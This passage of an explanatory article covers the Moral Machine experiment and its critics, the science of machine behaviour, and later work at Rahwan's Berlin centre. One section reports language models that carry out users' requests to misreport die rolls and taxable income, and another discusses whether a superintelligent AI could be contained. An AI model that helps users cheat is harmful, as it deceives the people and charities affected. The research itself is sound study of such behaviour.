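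### A voting system built from the answers

Some of the Moral Machine researchers had already tried to automate such decisions using visitors' answers. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to build a program that picks an outcome for any dilemma of the Moral Machine's kind. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Media Lab, included Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan. They argued that society's aggregated opinion can stand in for the right ethical principles, since philosophers have not agreed on what those are.

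The program describes each outcome by 23 numbers, including how many characters of each type are involved and whether they are crossing legally. It then estimates a list of weights, β, for each visitor, such that

P(visitor prefers outcome x to outcome z) = Φ(β · (x − z)).

The product β · (x − z) is the difference between the two outcomes' weighted scores, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts it into a probability. If a visitor's weights are 0.5 for each person saved and −0.3 if the group is jaywalking, saving three jaywalkers scores 1.2 and saving two legal crossers scores 1.0. The difference is 0.2, so the predicted probability that this visitor saves the jaywalkers is Φ(0.2), or about 58%.

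The next step averages the weights of all 1.3 million visitors into one list, because a car could not run millions of models in a split second. In an emergency, the car would score its options with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their model of preferences, the same option would be a winner under a wide class of common voting rules, so nobody has to decide which of those rules is fairest.

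In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten. These figures measure how much averaging changes the result, not how well the individual models predict visitors' choices. Each individual model was based on about 14 answers. In a simulation by Noothigattu and colleagues, using even 30 answers per voter produced the correct winner only 84.3% of the time. They acknowledged this problem, and also that the data include contentious features such as gender and omit probabilities and degrees of harm.

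Averaging can also leave a minority with less influence than its share of the population. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, modelled a population of two groups, each with its own list of weights, and calculated how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree. It wins less often the more the groups' weights differ. If the two lists are drawn as arrows, a 30% minority wins about 26% of the disputes when the arrows are at right angles and about 13% when they are 150 degrees apart.

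The result is worse if people misreport their weights to influence the outcome. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true view. Feffer and colleagues showed that the majority wins every dispute whenever the reports reach a stable state, in which neither side wants to change its report. One alternative is to let a randomly chosen person decide each case. This gives a minority its proportional share and gives nobody a reason to lie, but it has serious drawbacks.

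These calculations are more a warning about a future system than a criticism of the existing data, since visitors had little reason to answer strategically when no car would follow their answers. With two uniform groups, a majority vote on each case would give the minority nothing, so averaging honest answers is more generous to them.

### Should public opinion guide the rules?

Many critics rejected taking guidance from the public in this way, however well the votes are counted. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris (2019) attacked reasoning he attributed to the researchers: they find out what the public prefers, use this to reassure buyers and manufacturers, treat public agreement as a moral licence, and conclude that cars may be programmed to sacrifice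 people outside to save their occupants. The objection to treating agreement as a moral licence is serious, because a majority can agree on something wrong. But the conclusion about saving occupants does not fit the data, since visitors slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers.

Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, argued that the experiment had little to do with ethics and was essentially a market survey on whether people would accept a dangerous technology. The researchers' account partly supports this description. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad and colleagues wrote that a major reason for bringing regulation closer to citizens' preferences was to improve trust in and acceptance of self-driving cars.

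The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques made a different objection, which would apply even if every visitor had answered wisely. *Why the moral machine is a monster* argues that the site asks what one driver should do on one occasion, whereas "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". A choice that seems acceptable once can have unacceptable effects when every car makes it. In her example, all the cars in a supermarket car park swerve away from children and towards the elderly, so children could run around safely but old people could no longer go shopping. A rule that cars always swerve onto the pavement to avoid people in the road would make the road the safer place to walk. A rule that cars hit jaywalkers to spare other pedestrians would amount to a death penalty for a minor offence.

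Jaques also suggested policy options that the site left out: guardrails, better-placed crossings, clear sightlines, and perhaps a random choice in the cases that remain.

The car park example exaggerates the danger, because cars there move slowly and can nearly always brake. If real dilemmas are as rare as most people in this debate assume, a rule favouring the young would add very little to an old person's risk. But the objection does not depend on the size of the risk. Under a rule about age, one group knows in advance that it will bear the added risk, which is not the case under the general rule to reduce casualties that the German ethics commission could tolerate. A defender could reply that everyone who is old was once young, so a rule about age evens out over a lifetime, while a rule about gender or status does not. But people who are already old when the rule begins would bear the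 added risk without ever having benefited.

Awad and colleagues answered that policy experts should make the rules, not the public by referendum, but that experts need to know what citizens want, whether or not they follow those wishes. Experts who cannot agree might use public opinion as a tie-breaker.

This answer defends the *Nature* paper well. It is less convincing for the project as a whole, as LaCroix (2022) pointed out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, because three of the *Nature* paper's authors also worked on the voting system, where public opinion does produce the decision. Noothigattu and colleagues limited the system to cases that no technical solution or legal rule had settled, and they hoped to add ethical principles later. Within that limit, though, the data would determine the outcome.

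### Are these the right cases?

Engineers had a more practical objection, that cars do not face trolley problems. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, explained why by describing how a self-driving car is likely to make decisions. Its sensors give it an incomplete and slightly outdated picture, so it works with probabilities about where everything is. It repeatedly chooses an action, observes what happens and updates those probabilities, aiming for the best expected result in the long run. It is never certain that one action will kill three people and another will kill two. To teach the car how to respond to such cases, engineers would have to train it on a great many of them and specify the correct answers, which people disagree about.

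Such training could also lead to more deaths. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined two programmers who both want to save as many people as possible. One wants to fill half of the training data with unavoidable accidents. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and cause more accidents. If the second programmer is right, the car that saves the most people overall may occasionally hit five people instead of one. A person can therefore agree with the usual lesson of the trolley problem, that saving more lives is better, and still refuse to program a car to follow it in a crash.

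Awad and colleagues had never claimed that the dilemmas were realistic, and they defended the simple scenarios because simplicity lets an experiment isolate one factor at a time. They answered the objection that such dilemmas are improbable by arguing that a single real case could damage public trust far beyond its share of road deaths, since the few crashes of self-driving cars so far had received enormous press coverage.

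They also argued that the same trade-offs occur less visibly in ordinary driving. When a car drives between a lorry and a cyclist, the room it leaves each one shifts a little risk from one person to another. Over billions of such manoeuvres, these small differences in risk add up to deaths. Suppose conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for self-driving cars would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, so the total gives no reason to prefer either. This "statistical trolley problem" answers Roff's objection, but Awad and colleagues conceded that responses to the Moral Machine's simple dilemmas do not solve it and are only a starting point for studying it.

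Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, went further and held the project largely responsible for the social dilemma it was meant to solve, the conflict between the car people approve of and the car they would buy. They argued that the conflict appears only because the project shows people cases in which saving the greater number seems right. Most people think you may refuse to divert a trolley onto your own four children to save five strangers. Most would also object to a car that swerves into a belted passenger rather than an unbelted one because the belted passenger is more likely to survive. If morality allows for family ties and discourages recklessness, the moral car and the car people want to buy may be the same.

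The seatbelt case shows that morality involves more than counting lives, but the rest of the argument fits the evidence poorly. The surveys that found the dilemma took place in 2015, before the website existed, and participants who imagined a relative in the car still leaned towards the sacrifice. The Moral Machine also recorded preferences unrelated to the number of lives, such as sparing people who cross legally, and its later "Classic" mode included the case of pushing someone off a bridge. Furey and Hill also complained that the project did not control for the order of its cases, but the site randomised the order, and the team found that order made little difference.

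Critics worried that talk of trolley problems frightens people away from a technology that would save lives. Awad and colleagues reported testing this by comparing people who had already come across such dilemmas with people who had not, and by showing the dilemmas to people for the first time. They found no statistical evidence that the dilemmas harmed attitudes towards self-driving cars.

### Blame, risk and regulation

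The researchers also studied accidents caused by error. In the 2020 paper *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less than the driver. The researchers warned that juries might therefore be too lenient on faulty automation, and that safety standards may have to come from legislation. This work avoids Roff's objection because cars that share control with a driver are already on the road, so studying their mistakes doesn't require far-fetched scenarios.

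Bonnefon told the story of the Moral Machine for general readers in *The Car That Knew Too Much* (2021). He had already chaired a group of experts whose report on the ethics of automated vehicles the European Commission published in 2020. The report has 20 recommendations, and its approach to dilemmas is close to that of the critics. It focuses on how a car distributes risk at all times, rather than prescribing what the car should do in each unavoidable crash. Under this approach, a car's behaviour in a crash is acceptable if it follows from a distribution of risk that makes roads safer and treats different kinds of road users more equally. The report also calls for extra protection for cyclists and pedestrians, who are more exposed than people in cars.

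European law has since adopted part of this view. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles forbid weighing people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, as German law had done a year earlier. They also forbid putting the safety of people inside the vehicle ahead of the safety of those outside, which rules out the self-protective car that participants in the 2015 surveys preferred to buy. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 is more general, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and like the EU and German rules it does not follow the public's preference for sparing the young.

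### Testing language models

Since 2024, researchers have also posed the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and compared the answers with those of the website's human visitors. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Commercial models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) came fairly close to human preferences. Newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models applied particular principles more rigidly than people do. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues translated such dilemmas into more than 100 languages and gave them to 19 models. The models matched human preferences considerably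 better in some languages than in others.

LaCroix argued in 2022 that dilemmas like these cannot serve as a benchmark, meaning a set of test questions with a way to score the answers. A benchmark for image recognition works because a picture labelled "cat" does show a cat. Philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no agreed answer, and vary the details to learn what changes people's intuitions. Scoring a machine against survey results therefore measures how closely it agrees with the average respondent, not how ethically it performs. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) likewise argues that the Moral Machine data describe what people chose, while an ethics benchmark would need the morally correct choice.

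LaCroix considered the reply that there are no moral facts, so public acceptance is the best available standard. He granted that the data would then be the right tool, but objected that researchers often present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. His argument leaves room for studies that only describe how models behave. If a model's answers change with the language of the question, that is worth knowing whatever the right answer is.

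Treating a close match with people as a good result is harder to justify. The human answers used for comparison include a preference for executives over homeless people, but when visitors could state their preference on a slider, most said they wanted the two treated alike. A model that did this would score as less human on that feature.

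## The proposal for a science of machine behaviour and the move to Berlin, 2019–2026

The Moral Machine collected people's opinions on how cars should behave but did not measure the behaviour of any actual car. *Machine behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2019 by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, called for a science of what machines actually do. Its 23 authors included economists, biologists, political scientists and roboticists, as well as researchers at Microsoft, Facebook and Google.

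They proposed to study intelligent machines as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology", much as ethologists study animals. As with animals, this would mean understanding both what goes on inside a machine and the surroundings in which it operates. They used the term "AI agents" for any algorithm that makes decisions, however simple. An engineer usually tests whether a program does its job, such as whether an advertising program finds people who will buy. A behavioural scientist would also want to know whom the program leaves out, whether it acts differently elsewhere, and how people change in response to it.

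Rahwan and colleagues gave three reasons for a separate field. First, algorithms already rank news, set prices, score borrowers and advise on parole. Second, their behaviour is hard to predict from the code, as Rahwan had argued in his society-in-the-loop essay, and harder still when the environment keeps changing. Companies also tend to keep the code secret. Third, small effects on individuals can add up to large, unintended effects on society.

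### Four questions about a news feed

To organise the research, Rahwan and his colleagues borrowed a scheme from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for founding ethology. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of a behaviour covers its mechanism, its development, its function and its evolution. A bird's song, for instance, depends both on what the bird learned and on the history of its species.

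Suppose a news feed shows one user more and more angry political posts. The mechanism is whatever produces this behaviour now. Perhaps the program estimates how likely the user is to comment on each post and ranks the posts by that estimate. An angry post with an 8% chance of a comment would then appear above a calm report with a 2% chance. The same program would show a different feed to a user who never comments on politics.

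Development concerns how the program came to work this way. Engineers decided that it should predict comments and trained it on past records, and it has kept learning from users since. When someone argues under an angry post, the program learns from those comments and later shows more posts like it.

The function of a machine's behaviour is the benefit to somebody that makes the behaviour persist. Showing people angry posts, for example, may keep them on a site, where they see advertisements. Developers copy what succeeds, and Rahwan and colleagues pointed out that a site that does not aim for engagement may lose out to sites that do, or close.

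Evolution refers to how the design developed from earlier ones. The feed's program might be based on one that recommended products, and might still count clicks because they mattered for that purpose. Machines differ from animals here because a single software update can give millions of copies a new trait at once, and a patent or privacy law can stop a trait from spreading.

All four answers can be true together, and they suggest different remedies. The company could change the mechanism by giving comments less weight. But if anger is profitable, a company that does this alone may lose users to its rivals, and only an industry-wide rule would help. Functional explanations are easier to suggest than to test, however. Biologists can count an animal's offspring, but Rahwan and colleagues offered no comparable measure of an algorithm's success.

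### From single machines to hybrid systems

Researchers can ask these questions at three scales. At the smallest, they study one machine under different conditions, or several machines under the same conditions, for instance by placing identical advertisements on competing platforms. The group's work on Norman, a captioning program trained on gruesome material, was an early example of studying a single machine.

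At the next scale, machines act on one another. Trading programs respond to each other faster than any person can, and together they can cause a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices that none of their designers intended. The largest scale is the hybrid system, in which people and machines influence each other, as in the experiments with S#. Rahwan and colleagues considered hybrid systems among the hardest and most important to study, because people's choices train algorithms that then influence what people choose next. They wanted more research on this feedback outside the laboratory and over longer periods.

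Such research can get scientists into legal trouble. To find out how a platform treats different users, a researcher may have to set up fake profiles, which many platforms forbid. A company whose reputation suffers may sue. In the United States, it was unclear whether breaking a site's terms of service could bring criminal penalties under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Experiments on live systems could also harm ordinary users, so the authors asked for careful oversight and common ethical standards. They also wanted universities and public funders to help set up large, neutral, interdisciplinary studies.

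### A new field, and are machines actors?

Parts of this work had been under way for decades. Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, already knew that operators can come to rely on automated systems and miss their failures. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledged human factors and several neighbouring fields. They complained, however, that people who build AI rarely learn experimental methods or social theory, that behavioural scientists rarely know enough to judge an algorithm, and that the two groups had come together only in an ad hoc way. In Information Age's *It's time to study machine behaviour across disciplines, finds MIT paper*, the co-author Nick Obradovich said the aim was to find out whether the tools of the behavioural sciences could be used on machines.

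That is a better argument for collaboration than for a new science. The paper's examples came from researchers who had not used the name "machine behaviour". Still, the older fields may not have kept up with AI. De Winter and Eisma argued in *Ergonomics and human factors*, a reply to colleagues who defended human factors, that the discipline lags behind AI and remains entrenched in the achievements of the last century.

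Borrowed vocabulary is a separate problem. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, complained that AI researchers use words taken from psychology and neuroscience, whose old meanings mislead people. In psychology, "attention" means giving priority to some signals over others to guide behaviour, whereas in a language model it is a calculation that assigns weights to words. Floridi and Nobre did not discuss the 2019 paper, but its terms "development" and "evolution" carry a similar risk.

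Rahwan and colleagues had themselves warned against treating machines too much like people or animals. They wrote that machines may behave in ways that seem alien, and that scientists can take a program apart far more thoroughly than a living creature. Lanovaz (2022), in *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, gave a fuller defence. He imagined a robot that says "hello" to people and rats but eventually greets only people, because only people respond. Calling their response a "reinforcer" describes its effect on the greeting and implies nothing about what happens inside the robot. This defence works for words that describe a visible link between circumstances and behaviour, but it works less well for a word like "dishonest", which usually implies an intention.

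Other critics worry that talk of machine actors hides the people behind them. *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) cites the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who studied a music recommendation company and found human judgement in every part of its algorithms. Output data alone therefore cannot fully explain how an algorithm behaves. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues against analysing an AI system as if it were a person, because nobody can hold a simulated person to account, and recommends treating AI as the outcome of political processes.

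Rahwan and colleagues had already answered this objection by comparing machines to dogs. If a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible, but it is still useful to study how dogs behave. Responsibility is harder to assign for a news feed, though, because it has programmers, managers, advertisers and users, while a dog usually has one owner. Tinbergen's scheme supports a stronger reply, because it includes asking how the feed developed and what function its behaviour serves. Those questions soon lead to the engineers' decisions and the company's income, which a researcher who only records outputs will miss.

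### How far the idea has spread

By 2026 the paper had become a common starting point for research on language models and on AI agents, which use such models to carry out tasks. The chapter on behaviour in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) opens with the 2019 definition and presents behavioural study as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside a model. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls the paper a landmark.

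*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) contrasts research that explains a model's internals with research that predicts and shapes what an agent does in context. It covers single agents, groups of agents, and agents with people, almost exactly the three scales proposed in 2019. Experiments of this type now often compare models with humans. For example, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models and people set themselves different goals while learning.

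It is hard to say how much of this research the paper caused. Psychologists would probably have tested chatbots anyway, because chatbots answer questions in plain language and are much easier to study than a company's private news feed. Researchers have also not settled on one name for the work. Lanovaz wanted "machine behavior analysis" to be a branch of behaviour analysis, and *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) sets out its own agenda.

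Researchers have studied the effects of machines on people less systematically. In an open letter, *The missing discipline in AI*, Sacher, Michie and colleagues (2026) cited the 2019 paper and complained that developers rarely check whether their systems make users over-reliant, anxious or less confident over time. They distinguished the study of these effects from research on how models behave, whereas Rahwan and colleagues had wanted one field to cover both.

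### The Center for Humans and Machines

Eight days before the *Nature* paper came out, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced in *New Director* (2019) that Rahwan would move to Berlin to head a new Center for Humans and Machines. In the announcement he spoke of "a new social contract" for the digital age, the idea behind his society-in-the-loop essay. The MIT group ended in June 2020.

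*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), a paper from the early Berlin years, dealt with machines that do not yet exist. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, including Rahwan, considered a checker that could inspect any program and decide whether running it would harm people. For any program P, one can write a second program that simulates P in isolation and does something harmful if P ever finishes. The checker would classify the second program as harmful exactly when P finishes, so it could decide whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist. But the proof only rules out a checker that is right about every possible program. Programmers can often prove that a particular program stops, and the proof does not prevent them from verifying that a particular program is safe, or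 from running only verified programs.

Most of the Center's research has been experimental. In a 2021 overview, *The science of machine behaviour*, Köbis and Rahwan reviewed evidence on how AI can corrupt people's morals by setting a bad example or giving bad advice. The next step was to study people who delegate dishonest work to AI.

### Delegating dishonest tasks

Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, including Iyad Rahwan and Bonnefon, reported 13 experiments on this question in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

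| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose the data that trained the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues attributed the pattern to the moral discomfort of giving an explicit order. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine. This does not explain why even explicit rules reduced honesty by 20 percentage points, a drop the researchers had not expected.

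The 15% figure is also hard to interpret, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest and people who chose at random would have scored about 14%. The main findings held when the researchers instead compared the reported numbers, but random settings would have inflated those too.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. By contrast, many of the 975 human agents refused and reported honestly, although they earned more by following instructions. The result was the same when machines received the instructions meant for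 humans and humans received those meant for machines.

The fourth study used a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Machines complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of requests for full cheating on the die rolls. Human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks. This time participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for human agents.

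Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on most models in the die-roll task. The most effective warning was an outright ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. This is awkward in practice because someone has to write a separate ban for every task. GPT-4, the oldest model, responded best to the warnings. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. The effect of the dial does not depend on language models. The researchers advised designers to avoid interfaces that let users claim not to know how a machine will carry out their wishes.

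### Machine culture

The 2019 paper had suggested that people and machines might learn from each other and so change how knowledge accumulates over generations. The Center developed this into the idea of "machine culture", which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development defines as culture that machines mediate or generate. In the game of Go, for example, the program AlphaGo found strategies that players had missed for thousands of years, and there is evidence that people have begun to change how they play.

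*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, a 2025 preprint by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, tested whether such a discovery can survive after the machine is gone. The researchers paid 1,155 people to move through networks of linked nodes. Players had ten moves, and gained or lost points with each link they followed. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid immediate losses, so the researchers expected few to find it.

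They arranged the players in 30 populations of five generations, with eight players in each generation. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other fifteen, three players in the first generation were copies of a learning algorithm. The algorithm practised on 1,000 networks in five minutes, the time people needed for six. Players in later generations saw the previous generation's average scores, chose one of its members to learn from, and then recorded their own moves for the next generation. Every network was new, so players had to learn the strategy rather than memorise a route.

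Only one of the 600 people in the human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the players who could learn from a machine chose to do so. Nine of the fifteen populations kept the strategy through every later generation, and the other six learned it and then lost it. In the final generation, players in mixed populations still scored about 229 points more on average than those in human ones. In each later generation of the mixed populations, between 30% and 50% of the people described the strategy in their own words, which means many understood it and weren't just copying moves.

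The experiment shows that a machine's discovery can become part of what people know under favourable conditions. The researchers designed a task that people find hard to solve but fairly easy to learn, and displayed everyone's scores. In their computer simulation, the machines' lasting advantage depended on similar conditions and disappeared when learners copied someone at random. Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear whose method works best. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026 as *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*.

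### Experiments on imagined futures

The Center's other 2026 papers include a study of how TikTok's algorithm amplifies content and one on fears about AI across 20 countries, according to the publication list of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Rahwan has also promoted what he calls "science fiction science", experiments on situations that technology has not yet brought about. "We need to anticipate the traffic jams of AI before they happen", he says in the institute's *SPOTLIGHT 2026* (2026). The Moral Machine counts as an early example because participants answered questions about driverless cars that were not yet on sale.

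*Spook the Machine* (Brinkmann, Yakura and colleagues, 2026), a more playful study, ran over Halloween 2024. Visitors to a website made images to frighten 89 AI characters, each with a phobia, such as a fear of losing data or of being watched. A language model judged whether each image was frightening enough and wrote the character's reaction. Successful images went into a gallery that later visitors could see. In 18 days, 832 people made 15,719 images.

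Some characters reacted coldly and others with visible anxiety. Visitors took longer before their next attempt with the anxious characters, even after an image had failed to scare the character, but their images were no more varied or frightening. People increasingly repeated what had worked before when only scariness counted towards the score, while rewarding novelty kept the images more diverse. A language model did the scoring, so the results reflect that model's judgement of what is frightening. The visitors had also chosen to take part, many after reading about the site in the press, so they may have been unusually willing to play along with a machine that claimed to be afraid.
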